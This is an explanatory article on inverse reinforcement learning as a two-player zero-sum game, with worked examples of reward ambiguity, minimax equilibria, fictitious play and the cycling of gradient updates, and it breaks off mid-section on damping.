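# Inverse reinforcement learning as a two-player game, and why its training may not converge

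## What does inverse reinforcement learning do, and how does it alternate?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from an agent's behaviour. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each thing the agent might do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes this function, and an algorithm searches by trial and error for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible.

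Solving the inverse problem is useful when people can show what they want more easily than they can specify it. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving as an example. A driver balances following distance against speed, keeps clear of the kerb and pedestrians, perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, and tries not to change lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng knew how to drive but did not believe they could write down how much weight to give each of these considerations.

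Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer the reward behind observed behaviour. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer of an optimal controller could recover its cost function. In the 1970s, economists took up a similar problem when they tried to infer utility functions from people's choices. A typical IRL algorithm today alternates between updating a guessed reward and updating a learner's behaviour. It is not obvious whether this alternation converges.

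### States, policies and returns

The standard setting is a Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. These transition probabilities are called the dynamics. For a car, the state might include the positions and speeds of nearby traffic, and the actions are steering and braking.

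A policy π is a rule giving the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. A reward function r assigns a number r(s, a) to each action in each state. The return of a policy is the total reward it collects on average:

J(π, r) = E_π [ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ]

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less; for tasks of fixed length it is often simply 1.

The expert is whoever or whatever produced the behaviour under study, and π_E denotes the expert's policy. The learner has a finite set of demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions, and it can usually also act in the environment or a simulator of it. It does not observe π_E or the reward. Abbeel and Ng assume only that the expert is trying to maximise some reward, not that it necessarily succeeds.

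### Too many rewards fit

Requiring the expert's policy to have the highest possible return is not enough to identify a useful reward function, because a reward of zero everywhere meets that requirement. Every policy then has return zero, so all policies are optimal, including the expert's. Any constant reward has the same defect in a task of fixed length.

Ruling out constant rewards does not help much, because different rewards can still share the same best policy. Doubling a reward leaves the best policy unchanged, and so does potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state. Over a long discounted run, these additions cancel to leave only −Φ of the starting state, which the agent cannot control. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat such differences as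 harmless because they never change what is optimal. They point to a worse kind of ambiguity, in which two rewards may agree wherever the expert went but recommend different actions in states that no demonstration reached, such as icy roads when the expert was recorded driving only in summer.

So the learner needs another criterion to choose among the rewards that fit. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, proposed taking the reward that separates the observed policy most sharply from the alternatives. Alexander (2018), in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, explains that for small problems the method maximises the gap between the expert's action and the next best one, and penalises large rewards to keep the answer simple. Maximising the gap steers the learner away from the zero reward, which has a gap of zero. The size of the rewards also needs a cap,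 because otherwise multiplying every reward by a thousand would widen the gap a thousandfold. Later methods mostly use a different criterion, based on entropy, which is described below.

### Rewards built from features

A reward with a separate number for every state and action is hard to learn from a few demonstrations. Much of the theory therefore assumes that the reward is linear in known features:

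r(s, a) = w · φ(s, a)

Here φ(s, a) is a list of measurable quantities, such as whether the car has just hit something or is in the middle lane, and w is an unknown list of weights. In one experiment, Abbeel and Ng divided a grid environment of 128 by 128 cells into 64 blocks with one feature each, which left 64 weights to find instead of 16,384 separate rewards.

Linearity has a very convenient consequence. The weights do not depend on what happens during a run, so they come out of the average, and the return becomes

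J(π, r) = w · μ(π), where μ(π) = E_π [ Σ_t γ^t φ(s_t, a_t) ]

The vector μ(π) holds the policy's feature expectations, the average amount of each feature the policy accumulates. If the learner's feature expectations equal the expert's, the learner and the expert have equal returns for every w, including the true w, which is unknown.

Suppose that the only features are seconds spent in the middle lane and number of collisions, and that the expert averages 40 seconds and 0.01 collisions per trip. With weights of 1 and −1,000, the expert's return is 40 − 10 = 30. A learner with the same two averages also gets 30, and it would tie with the expert under any other weights. If the match is only approximate, with the two vectors of feature expectations within ε of each other, the returns differ by at most ε for any weight vector of length at most 1.

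The learner can match the expert's features without copying its actions. It might spend its 40 seconds in the middle lane on a different stretch of road. It might also flip a coin before each trip to choose between a policy that averages 20 seconds and one that averages 60. Abbeel and Ng use such mixtures, choosing a policy at random once at the start of a run, because a mixture's feature expectations are the weighted average of those of its component policies.

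In practice, the learner has to estimate the expert's feature expectations by averaging over the demonstrations, so a small sample gives a noisy target. The argument above also covers only rewards that the features can express. Abbeel and Ng show that if the true reward contains something else, the learner's shortfall grows in proportion to the largest missing term. For example, a learner whose features leave out braking will not learn an expert's habit of braking gently for a sleeping passenger.

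### The loop

What remains is to find a policy whose feature expectations match. The usual procedure looks like this:

```
start with some reward r
repeat:
    inner step:  train a policy π to get the highest return under r
    outer step:  compare π with the demonstrations,
                 and change r so that the expert scores better
                 relative to π
until a stopping rule holds
output π, or r, or both
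```

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, call the two parts the inner loop and the outer loop, since the inner step is usually a long computation in its own right. (Some versions update the reward first. That changes nothing important.)

For linear rewards the outer step can be very simple. In the version that Gleave and Toyer give, it is a small move of the weights:

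w ← w + α (μ(π_E) − μ(π))

with α a step size. If the expert averages 40 seconds in the middle lane and the current learner 10, the weight on the middle lane goes up, and the next inner step has a reason to produce a policy that stays there longer. If the learner overshoots to 55, the weight comes down again. Once the feature expectations match, the update is zero. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm has the same two parts but compares the expert with all the policies found so far. In either version the steps pull one quantity, the expert's return minus the learner's, in opposite directions.

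The inner step is the slow part, because each pass solves a whole reinforcement learning problem for a reward that the outer step is about to change. Swamy and colleagues consider this backwards, because it turns the fairly easy task of imitation into repeatedly solving a harder one. They also prove that in some environments, getting a return that falls short of the expert's by no more than half the maximum possible value takes a number of interactions that grows like the number of actions raised to the power of the number of steps. With 4 actions and 20 steps, 4^20 is about a trillion. Those environments were constructed to be hard. The inner step takes fewer interactions in ordinary environments, but it is still slow.

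### Entropy regularisation

Another weakness of the inner step as written is that the policy with the highest return may not be unique, and it can change abruptly when the reward changes only slightly. For example, in a single decision between two actions where the second has reward 0, the best policy always takes the first if its reward is 0.01 and never takes it if its reward is −0.01. A small change to the weights in the outer step can therefore reverse the policy's behaviour.

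Entropy regularisation smooths this out by paying the policy a bonus for randomness. The inner step now maximises

J(π, r) + β H(π)

where H(π) is the entropy of the policy's action choices, added up over the run, and β > 0 sets how much the bonus counts. The maximiser is the soft-optimal policy. In a one-step problem its form is explicit:

π(a) = exp(r(a)/β) / Σ_b exp(r(b)/β)

so each action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward over β. With rewards of 1 and 0 and β = 1, the better action gets probability 0.73. At β = 0.1 it gets more than 0.9999, and at β = 10 only 0.52. The change from 0.01 to −0.01, which flipped the policy before, now moves the probability from 0.5025 to 0.4975 when β = 1.

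Over several steps, the same formula applies in each state, with a soft value Q(s, a) in place of the immediate reward r(s, a). Q(s, a) is r(s, a) plus the discounted reward and entropy bonus that the agent can expect afterwards. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that for any β > 0 this policy is unique and the best achievable value varies smoothly with the reward.

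Many policies can match the expert's feature expectations, and the maximum-entropy approach uses the bonus to pick the most random among them. Gleave and Toyer show that this is the soft-optimal policy for a reward linear in the features, and that the weights w are the multipliers that enforce the match. This policy also gives every action some positive probability, so the model can treat an expert's lapse as a random mistake instead of something impossible.

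The zero reward is no longer a universal excuse. With β > 0 it makes just one policy optimal, the one that picks all actions with equal probability, and few experts behave like that. Much of the ambiguity survives, though. Cao and colleagues prove that for a given policy π, with positive probability on every action, one can choose any function v of the state and the reward

r(s, a) = β log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

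makes π soft-optimal. Here s′ is the next state. Counting makes the result plausible. With 100 states and 4 actions a reward has 400 entries, while a policy fixes only 300 independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state add up to one. That leaves 100 free, one per state, even for an observer who knows the expert's policy perfectly.

### Two goals

Whether this leftover freedom matters depends on what the user wants. The user may want a policy that performs as well as the expert in the environment where the expert acted. Abbeel and Ng pursue this goal, and they say their algorithm need not recover the true reward, because their guarantee rests only on matching feature expectations. Or the user may want a reward that can be used to train a new policy after the environment has changed.

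Behavioural cloning aims only to imitate, using supervised learning to fit a policy directly to the recorded states and actions without acting in the environment. IRL fits a reward and lets the learner act during training, so the learner experiences the consequences of its own mistakes. A cloned policy may not experience the consequences of its mistakes until it is in use.

The formula from Cao and colleagues shows that a reward can meet the first goal perfectly and do no better than a cloned policy on the second. If v is zero, the reward is β log π_E(a | s), which scores each action by how likely the expert was to take it. Training on this reward reproduces the expert exactly, but it does so under any dynamics, because the soft value of every state is then zero and later states don't affect the choice of action. Suppose a delivery robot learned from an expert who turned left at a junction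 because the depot lay that way. If someone re-lays the corridors so that the right turn leads to the depot, a robot trained on this reward will still turn left.

Recovering a reward that can be reused in other environments takes more varied evidence. Cao and colleagues show that observing an expert pursue the same reward in two sufficiently different environments can determine that reward up to a constant. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure how well a learned reward transfers. For each environment in a set, they take the optimal policy for the learned reward, score it under the expert's true reward, and record how far it falls short of the best possible score. Their measure is the worst shortfall across the set. Their learner also chooses which environment the expert should demonstrate in next, and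 in their experiments it reached equally transferable rewards with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with. The guarantees assume a reward linear in known features, so they are still some way from covering a robot that works from camera images.

A good reward does not guarantee a good policy either. A run of the loop can end with a reward close to the expert's but a policy that the inner step has only partly trained. That run has failed at imitation, although training a new policy on the learned reward could still succeed.

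## Why is the alternation a two-player game?

The quantity that the loop's two steps pull in opposite directions is the imitation gap:

L(π, r) = J(π_E, r) − J(π, r)

The inner step raises J(π, r), which lowers L because the expert's return does not depend on the learner's policy. The outer step raises L. The loop is therefore a game between a policy player, who chooses π to make L small, and a reward player, who chooses r to make it large. The game is zero-sum because any change in L that helps one player hurts the other by the same amount.

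Wu, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the whole problem as

min over π in Π, max over r in R, of L(π, r)

where Π is the set of policies open to the learner and R is the set of rewards open to the reward player. For each policy, find the reward under which it falls furthest short of the expert. Then pick the policy for which this worst shortfall is smallest.

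A best response is the strategy that does best against a fixed strategy of the other player. If the inner step runs to completion, it computes the policy player's best response to the current reward. The outer step usually adjusts the reward to increase the gap without finding the reward player's best response. For a linear reward, the gap is w · (μ(π_E) − μ(π)), and its slope with respect to w is μ(π_E) − μ(π), the direction in which the weight update from the previous section moves. An equilibrium is a pair (π, r) from which neither player gains by changing its own choice alone.

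The expert's real reward is presumably not adversarial, but *A unifying, game-theoretic framework for imitation learning* (Swamy, 2021) explains why one might choose the reward adversarially when the real one is unknown. There are many ways to measure how far a learner is from an expert, and a poor choice can be dangerous. If half the demonstrations swerve left around a tree and half swerve right, a learner that minimises the popular Kullback–Leibler divergence may steer between the two and hit the tree. Without knowing which measure is right, one can minimise the worst case across them.

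### How the set of rewards shapes the game

The rewards in R need a limit on their size, as in Ng and Russell's method. For linear rewards, the limit applies to the weights, and its shape matters. Suppose the expert accumulates 3 more units of one feature than the learner and 4 fewer of another, so that μ(π_E) − μ(π) = (3, −4).

| Weights open to the reward player | Best response | Worst-case gap |
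|---|---|---|
| Each weight between −1 and 1 | (1, −1) | 7 |
| Weight vector of length at most 1 | (0.6, −0.8) | 5 |
| Non-negative weights that sum to 1 | (1, 0) | 3 |

*Stochastic convex optimization for provably efficient apprenticeship learning* (Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros, 2022) proves that when each weight is between −1 and 1, the worst-case gap is the sum of the absolute differences between the learner's and the expert's feature expectations. When the limit is on the weight vector's length, the best response is the difference between the two vectors of feature expectations, scaled to length 1, and the gap is the ordinary distance between them. *Online Apprenticeship Learning* (Shani, Zahavy and Mannor, 2021) uses this to show that Abbeel and Ng's feature matching is the same game with the reward player's best response already substituted in. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021)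 instead starts from the distance between the learner's behaviour and the expert's and derives a game from it.

Non-negative weights give the smallest gap because they cannot penalize the learner's 4 extra units of the second feature. They encode the assumption that more of any feature is never bad.

### Syed and Schapire's game

Syed and Schapire (2007) worked out this last version in detail in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*. They build a matrix with one row per feature and one column per deterministic policy, which is a policy that always takes the same action in a given state. Each entry is the policy's expectation for that feature minus the expert's. This is the imitation gap with its sign reversed, so in their version the policy player tries to make the entry large.

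A small invented example has two features, speed and safety, and three driving policies. The expert scores 0.5 on both features. Policy A scores 0.9 on speed and 0.3 on safety, B scores the reverse, and C scores 0.2 on both.

| | A (fast) | B (careful) | C (slow and careless) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | +0.4 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Safety | −0.2 | +0.4 | −0.3 |

If the policy player must commit to a single column before the reward player chooses weights, it can guarantee itself only −0.2. If it picks A, for example, the reward player puts all the weight on safety. If the reward player must commit first, its best choice is equal weights, and the policy player then gets 0.1 from either A or B, which is 0.3 more than it can guarantee by going first.

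Mixing removes this difference. Syed and Schapire allow mixed policies, which are the random mixtures that Abbeel and Ng use. An even mixture of A and B scores 0.6 on both features, so it beats the expert by 0.1 whatever the weights are, and it no longer matters who commits first. The reward player could already mix, because non-negative weights that sum to 1 are a mixture of rows. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that max-min equals min-max in every finite zero-sum game once both players can mix. This common number is the value of the game.

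In realistic problems, the game matrix is far too big to write down. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 4^100 deterministic policies, or about 10^60. Syed and Schapire therefore use a multiplicative-weights algorithm that never builds the matrix. It only needs to find a best policy for given weights and measure that policy's features.

### Why the learner can keep up with the expert, or beat it

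The expert may act randomly, while Syed and Schapire's mixtures contain only deterministic policies, so it isn't obvious that the learner can always match the expert. Suppose the reward player commits first. The learner then faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a fixed reward. Every such problem has a deterministic optimal policy, which earns at least as much as the expert. Syed and Schapire then use the minimax theorem, which says that the order of play does not affect the game's value. The learner can therefore also go first and choose a mixture that earns at least as much as the expert, whichever reward the other player picks.

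*Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) reaches the same result more directly by letting the learner choose any stationary policy, meaning one whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. The learner can then choose the expert's own policy, which gives a payoff of exactly zero.

In the driving example the value is 0.1, so the learner can do strictly better than the expert. It does this by partly ignoring the expert and relying on the assumption that speed and safety are both good. If the true weight on speed were negative, the extra 0.1 of speed would be a loss.

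Syed and Schapire recommend that a designer who does not know a feature's sign include both the feature and its negative. Doing this for every feature lowers the game's value to exactly zero. Any surplus over the expert on one feature is then a deficit on its negative, so the learner can avoid a deficit only by matching the expert exactly. In the example, it would have to play A and B with probability 3/8 each and the much worse C with probability 1/4, which lowers both scores back to 0.5.

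Syed and Schapire used a simulator of a three-lane highway to compare their method with Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm, which matches the expert's features. The features were for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove fast and did not care about collisions, and another drove slowly while trying to hit cars and leave the road.

| | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
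|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Feature matching | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Syed and Schapire's method | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Feature matching | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Syed and Schapire's method | Medium | 0 | 0 |

Feature matching reproduced the bad expert, whereas the game-based learner drove at medium speed and hit nothing. The game-based learner did the same with no expert, when Syed and Schapire set the expert's feature expectations to zero and looked for the best policy under the worst weights. So the signs of the features probably explain most of the result in the bad-expert case. This toy simulator has three well-chosen features. In a task where nobody can name the good features in advance, the demonstrations have to supply much more of the information.

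### From the worst case to the true reward

What matters in the end is the learner's performance under the expert's unknown true reward, r*. The game helps because a maximum is at least as large as any of the numbers it ranges over. If r* belongs to R, then

L(π, r*) ≤ max over r in R of L(π, r)

A policy with a worst-case gap of 0.5 therefore falls at most 0.5 short of the expert under the true reward r*, whichever reward in R that is. But a policy can be excellent under r* and still have a large worst-case gap, because some other reward in R penalises a harmless difference from the expert, such as taking another route of the same length.

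If r* lies outside R, the bound weakens, as Abbeel and Ng's does when the features omit something the reward depends on. Suppose some r in R differs from r* by at most ε_R in every state. The error in each discounted return is then at most ε_R/(1 − γ). The gap is the difference between two returns, so the bound grows by 2ε_R/(1 − γ), a term that also appears in Syed and Schapire's guarantee. With γ = 0.99 and returns between −100 and 100, an ε_R of 0.01 adds a tolerable 2 to the bound, but an ε_R of 0.3 would add 60 and make the guarantee nearly useless.

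This is an argument for making R large. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) points out that a restricted class may fail to produce exact imitation, since it may contain no reward that captures what the expert does. But it also notes a drawback to giving up restricted classes, which is that they allowed earlier methods to scale to large environments.

Noise in the expert's estimated feature expectations adds further error. In Syed and Schapire's bound, the number of demonstrations needed to limit this error grows with the logarithm of the number of features. To estimate every feature expectation to within a tenth of its largest possible value, with 95% confidence, about 1,200 demonstrations are enough for 10 features and about 2,100 for 1,000 features.

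### Matching moments

The same reasoning works without a fixed list of features. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) lets the reward player choose any function of state and action from a class. The expected total of such a function under a policy is called a moment, and feature expectations are the moments of functions that are features. A policy that matches all of the expert's moments earns the same return as the expert under every reward in the class.

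They assume that the learner could in principle play the expert's policy and that the class of reward functions contains the negative of each of its members. The value of the game is then zero. The policy player can guarantee zero by playing π_E. The reward player can guarantee at least zero against any policy, because if a function scores the learner above the expert, its negative does the opposite.

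No real algorithm reduces the worst-case gap to exactly zero, so Swamy and colleagues bound the loss from an approximate solution. If the gap is ε per step, the loss under the true reward over T steps is at most proportional to εT. For behavioural cloning, which compares actions only in states that the expert visited, their bound is proportional to εT².

The example of a cliff shows where the extra factor of T comes from. Suppose a learner steps off the edge with probability 0.1 at the first of 100 steps, and then loses one unit of reward at every step spent at the bottom. Its expected loss is about 10. The expert never fell, so a comparison on the expert's states includes only the bad first action, an error of 0.1 spread over 100 steps, or 0.001 per step. The loss is this error multiplied by 100². The reward player in the IRL game is given the learner's own runs and can penalise every step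 at the bottom, so the gap is 0.1 per step and the loss is the gap multiplied by 100. The fall loses the same reward in both cases, but the game's training objective includes all of that loss, so a learner with a small worst-case gap cannot be falling often.

### Where the convexity lies

The minimax theorem requires two players with opposed aims, strategy sets in which any weighted average of two strategies is also a strategy, and a payoff that is concave in the maximizing player's strategy and convex in the minimizing player's. Mixed policies meet the last two conditions by construction. Ordinary policies meet them when described by their visit frequencies instead of their action probabilities.

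Let d(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s. The literature calls d the occupancy measure. The return is

J(π, r) = Σ_{s,a} d(s, a) r(s, a)

which is linear in d for fixed r and linear in r for fixed d. So the imitation gap is linear in each player's choice separately. The possible values of d also form a convex set, because they are exactly the non-negative numbers that satisfy one linear equation per state:

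Σ_a d(s, a) = ν(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′)

Here ν(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P(s | s′, a′) is the probability of moving to s after taking a′ in s′. The visits to a state are the runs that start there plus the discounted arrivals. A valid d is produced by the policy that takes action a in state s with probability d(s, a) / Σ_b d(s, b).

The return is not linear in the action probabilities themselves. Suppose a learner in a corridor with two doors earns 1 for getting through both, and the run ends as soon as it fails to push one. A policy that pushes each door with probability p has an expected return of p². Always pushing earns 1 and never pushing earns 0, so picking one of these two policies at random before each run, with equal probability, earns 0.5 on average. Averaging their action probabilities instead gives p = 0.5, which earns only 0.25 on average.

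Averaging the visit frequencies gives the correct stationary policy. Under the mixture, every run reaches the first door and half of them push it. Only those runs reach the second door, and they all push it too. The matching stationary policy therefore pushes the first door with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 1, and it earns 0.5. Syed and colleagues prove that every mixed policy has a stationary equivalent, constructed this way, with the same return under every reward.

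A learner trained by gradient steps, however, adjusts action probabilities or the parameters of a neural network that outputs them. In the corridor, the slope of p² at p = 0 is zero, so a learner that starts out never pushing gets no signal to change, even though its policy is the worst possible. *Stochastic Optimization under Hidden Convexity* (2024) places imitation among problems that are convex in a quantity the learner controls only indirectly, through its policy. Kamoutsi and colleagues observe that policy-gradient imitation methods work well in practice but have no guarantee about the quality of the points they converge to. Similarly, L is linear in the reward but not in the weights of a neural network that computes it. The equilibrium exists in the space of visit frequencies and rewards, which training searches only indirectly, by adjusting the weights of the two networks.

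### A game with two actions

A much smaller game can show how the two players behave. It has one state and one decision, left or right. The expert goes left 70% of the time, and the learner goes left with probability p. The reward is w for left and −w for right, with w between −1 and 1.

The expert's return is 0.7w − 0.3w = 0.4w. The learner's is pw − (1 − p)w = (2p − 1)w. Subtracting gives

L = 2w(0.7 − p)

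If the learner goes left too rarely, so that p is below 0.7, the reward player's best response is w = 1, which rewards going left as much as possible. If p is above 0.7, the best response is w = −1. The worst-case gap is therefore 2|0.7 − p|, which is zero only at p = 0.7. The policy player's best response is to go left every time if w is positive and right every time if w is negative.

The only equilibrium is p = 0.7 and w = 0, and the value of the game is zero. If w were positive, the policy player would choose p = 1, and the reward player would then switch to w = −1. If w were negative, the policy player would choose p = 0, and the reward player would switch to w = 1. So w must be 0 at equilibrium. p must then be 0.7, because at any other p the reward player could raise the gap by changing w.

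No deterministic policy is part of an equilibrium. Always going left has a worst-case gap of 0.6, and always going right has one of 1.4. But if the designer knew that left was good and fixed w = 1, only the policy player would have a choice to make, and the problem would be ordinary reinforcement learning. The learner would then always go left and beat the expert by 0.6.

The equilibrium reward is the zero reward that the previous section rejected as uninformative. At w = 0 every p is a best response, so someone who kept only the final reward and trained a new policy on it could get any behaviour. The equilibrium policy is still p = 0.7, because at any other p the reward player could do better by moving w away from 0.

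Entropy regularisation changes the reward at equilibrium. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study the game with an entropy bonus βH(π), and identify this version as the basis of both maximum-entropy IRL and generative adversarial imitation learning. It is equivalent to maximum likelihood when demonstrations are unlimited. In the two-action game, the policy player's best response becomes p = 1/(1 + exp(−2w/β)), which equals 0.7 when w = (β/2) ln(7/3), or about 0.42 for β = 1. Training a fresh policy on that reward with the same bonus also gives p = 0.7.

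## Why can the two players go round in circles?

The two-action game has a single equilibrium, at p = 0.7 and w = 0, but training may not reach it. Each player's move changes what the other should do next. Suppose that both steps of the loop run to completion, so that each player gives a best response to the other's last move, and that the learner starts by always going left.

| Move | p | w | Imitation gap L |
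|---|---|---|---|
| Reward player answers "always left" | 1 | −1 | 0.6 |
| Policy player answers | 0 | −1 | −1.4 |
| Reward player answers "always right" | 0 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Policy player answers | 1 | 1 | −0.6 |

The learner is back to always going left, and the same four moves repeat forever. Half of its policies go left, so even a mixture of all of them goes left 50% of the time instead of the expert's 70%, with a worst-case gap of 0.4, and playing more rounds doesn't help. An expert who went left 51% or 99% of the time would produce the same moves, because the reward player's move depends only on whether the learner goes left more or less often than the expert.

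Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the general point in Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, where he compares his own proposal with Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. He treats the reward as a classifier, Eva, that tries to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's. If Eva trains only on the learner's current strategy, the two may loop indefinitely, "with Eva losing at every turn". In the two-action game, the gap is −1.4 or −0.6 each time the learner finishes retraining, so the current reward always scores the learner above the expert. The reward player loses 1 per round on average, although it would have lost nothing by holding w at 0. Just before each retraining, when the reward player has moved last, the learner is behind instead, also by 1 on average.

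Christiano's remedy is to train Eva on all the strategies that have appeared so far, as Abbeel and Ng do. He gives the strategies equal weight and adds regularisation that rewards unpredictable play. He adds that players able to foresee where the exchange leads could choose good strategies at the start without iterating, but current training methods do iterate.

### Answering the whole history

In a variant of this game, the reward player responds to the average of all past policies, while the policy player still responds to the latest reward. The next reward favours right if the share of lefts so far is above 70%, and left if it is below 70%.

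| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner goes | L | R | L | L | R | L | L | R | L | L |
| Share of lefts so far | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

After ten rounds the mixture matches the expert exactly, and it stays close afterwards. An exact match after t rounds would need 0.7t lefts. A left happens only when there is no surplus over this number, and it adds 0.3 to the surplus. A right happens only when there is no deficit, and it subtracts 0.7. The count is therefore never off by more than 0.7, and the mixture's worst-case gap is at most 1.4/t, or 0.014 after 100 rounds.

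Each individual policy still always goes left or always goes right, so a user who keeps only the last one gains nothing from the change.

In the standard form of IRL, as Swamy and colleagues describe it, the reward player begins each round by choosing the reward that maximises the expert's lead over a uniform mixture of all the policies so far, plus a regulariser. The policy player then solves the reinforcement learning problem for that reward alone. They also describe the reverse, in which the policy player trains on the average of all past rewards and the reward player responds only to the latest policy.

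If each player best-responds to the average of the other's past strategies, they are using fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951 as a way to compute equilibria. Julia Robinson proved the same year that the players' average strategies converge to equilibrium in every finite zero-sum game. Her result depends on the game being zero-sum. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) recounts how Lloyd Shapley found a non-zero-sum variant of rock-paper-scissors in 1964 in which fictitious play never converges.

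Convergence can also be extremely slow. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the duality gap, the total the two players could gain by switching to best responses, shrinks like 1/√t after t rounds. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, construct games in which it shrinks only like t^(−1/k), for any whole number k of 2 or more. Their game for k = 4 has 20 actions per player, and cutting its gap tenfold takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. One source of the delay appears in their simplest case, which is built on rock-paper-scissors. The players repeat each action in runs that get longer every cycle, because an average over a long history takes many new moves to shift. IRL problems need not resemble these constructed games, but Robinson's theorem alone does not guarantee convergence in a reasonable time.

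### Small steps

Neural networks do not jump to best responses. They take small gradient steps, which might seem gentle enough to avoid the problem. To see what happens, write x = 2p − 1, so that x runs from −1 for always right to 1 for always left, and ignore the bounds on x and w for the moment. The gap becomes

L = w(0.4 − x)

and the equilibrium is x = 0.4, w = 0. Let u = x − 0.4 be the learner's error. If both players take a gradient step of size α at the same time, the policy player downhill and the reward player uphill, the update is

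```
u ← u + αw        matrix  [  1   α ]
w ← w − αu                [ −α   1 ]

eigenvalues  1 ± αi
```

Repeated multiplication by this matrix turns the point (u, w) around the equilibrium and increases its distance from it. The imaginary part of the eigenvalues reflects the turning, and the distance grows each round by a factor equal to their modulus, √(1 + α²). With α = 0.1, this factor is √1.01, or about 1.005. The point circles the equilibrium about once every 63 rounds, and after 100 rounds it is 64% further away than at the start.

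Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, analyse the same system as a model of generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. They also treat alternating steps, where the second player sees the first player's new position before moving. If the policy player goes first, the reward update becomes w ← w − α(u + αw), and the matrix changes in one corner:

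```
[  1      α    ]      eigenvalues  1 − α²/2 ± αi√(1 − α²/4)
[ −α   1 − α²  ]
```

When the players take turns, the eigenvalues of their update have modulus exactly 1 for any step size α below 2. The quantity u² + w² + αuw never changes, so the players stay on a fixed ellipse around the equilibrium and never converge to it. With α = 0.1, the ellipse is almost a circle, and the distance from equilibrium varies by only about 5% over a lap. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) shows that alternating steps also stay bounded in larger games of this kind if the step size is small enough, whereas simultaneous steps diverge at every step size.

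The average does get closer to equilibrium. Each update lowers w by α times the learner's current error, so the errors add up to the total fall in w divided by α. Since w stays bounded, the average error shrinks like 1/t. For simultaneous steps without bounds, w grows without limit, and Gidel and colleagues show that the average diverges too. In *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games*, Nan, Iyengar and colleagues (2025) prove the 1/t rate for alternating steps with bounded strategies, provided that some equilibrium gives every action positive probability. Their numerical worst-case calculations suggest that the rate for simultaneous steps is only 1/√t.

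With the bounds back in the two-action game, the players stop spiralling outward but keep circling. If they step simultaneously from p = 0.5 and w = 0, the learner first reaches p = 1 at about round 90, and its probability of choosing left then swings between about 35% and 100%. The players also keep circling if the steps shrink. With step sizes of 1/10, 1/11, 1/12 and so on, their distance from the centre grows by only about 5% in total, but they still complete infinitely many laps, each taking more rounds than the last.

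### Why cycling is so common

In the limit of very small steps, the rate of change of u is w and the rate of change of w is −u, so the distance from equilibrium is constant and the players move in a circle. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) prove something similar for a large family of learning rules in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*. In these rules, each player keeps a running total of what each action would have earned, and plays the mixture of actions with the highest total after subtracting a regularisation term. Gradient steps and multiplicative weights are special cases.

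Their result covers zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium, where every action has positive probability. They show that a certain function of the running totals stays constant, much as u² + w² does in the two-action game, and that the motion preserves volume, so a region of starting points cannot shrink to a single point. From these two facts they deduce that almost every run returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. This holds even if the players use different regularisers. Both players also have vanishing regret (they do about as well as their best fixed strategy in hindsight), so low regret does not show that play has settled.

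Some imitation problems don't cycle because cycling needs an interior equilibrium. If the expert in the two-action game always went left, the gap would be w(1 − x), and a gradient step could never lower w. The reward for left would rise until it was positive, the learner would move to x = 1, and both players would stop. If the expert goes left only 70% of the time, the learner can overshoot by going left more often than the expert does.

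### Damping

A pendulum without friction swings for ever, and a little friction brings it to rest. The equivalent of friction here is a penalty that makes extreme strategies costly. Add (β/2)x² to the policy player's objective, with β = 0.5, and keep the simultaneous steps. The learner's update becomes x ← x + α(w − βx). The equilibrium moves to x = 0.4, w = 0.2, and the deviations from it follow

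```
[ 1 − αβ   α ]   =   [  0.95   0.1 ]      eigenvalues  0.975 ± 0.097i
[  −α      1 ]       [ −0.1    1   ]
```

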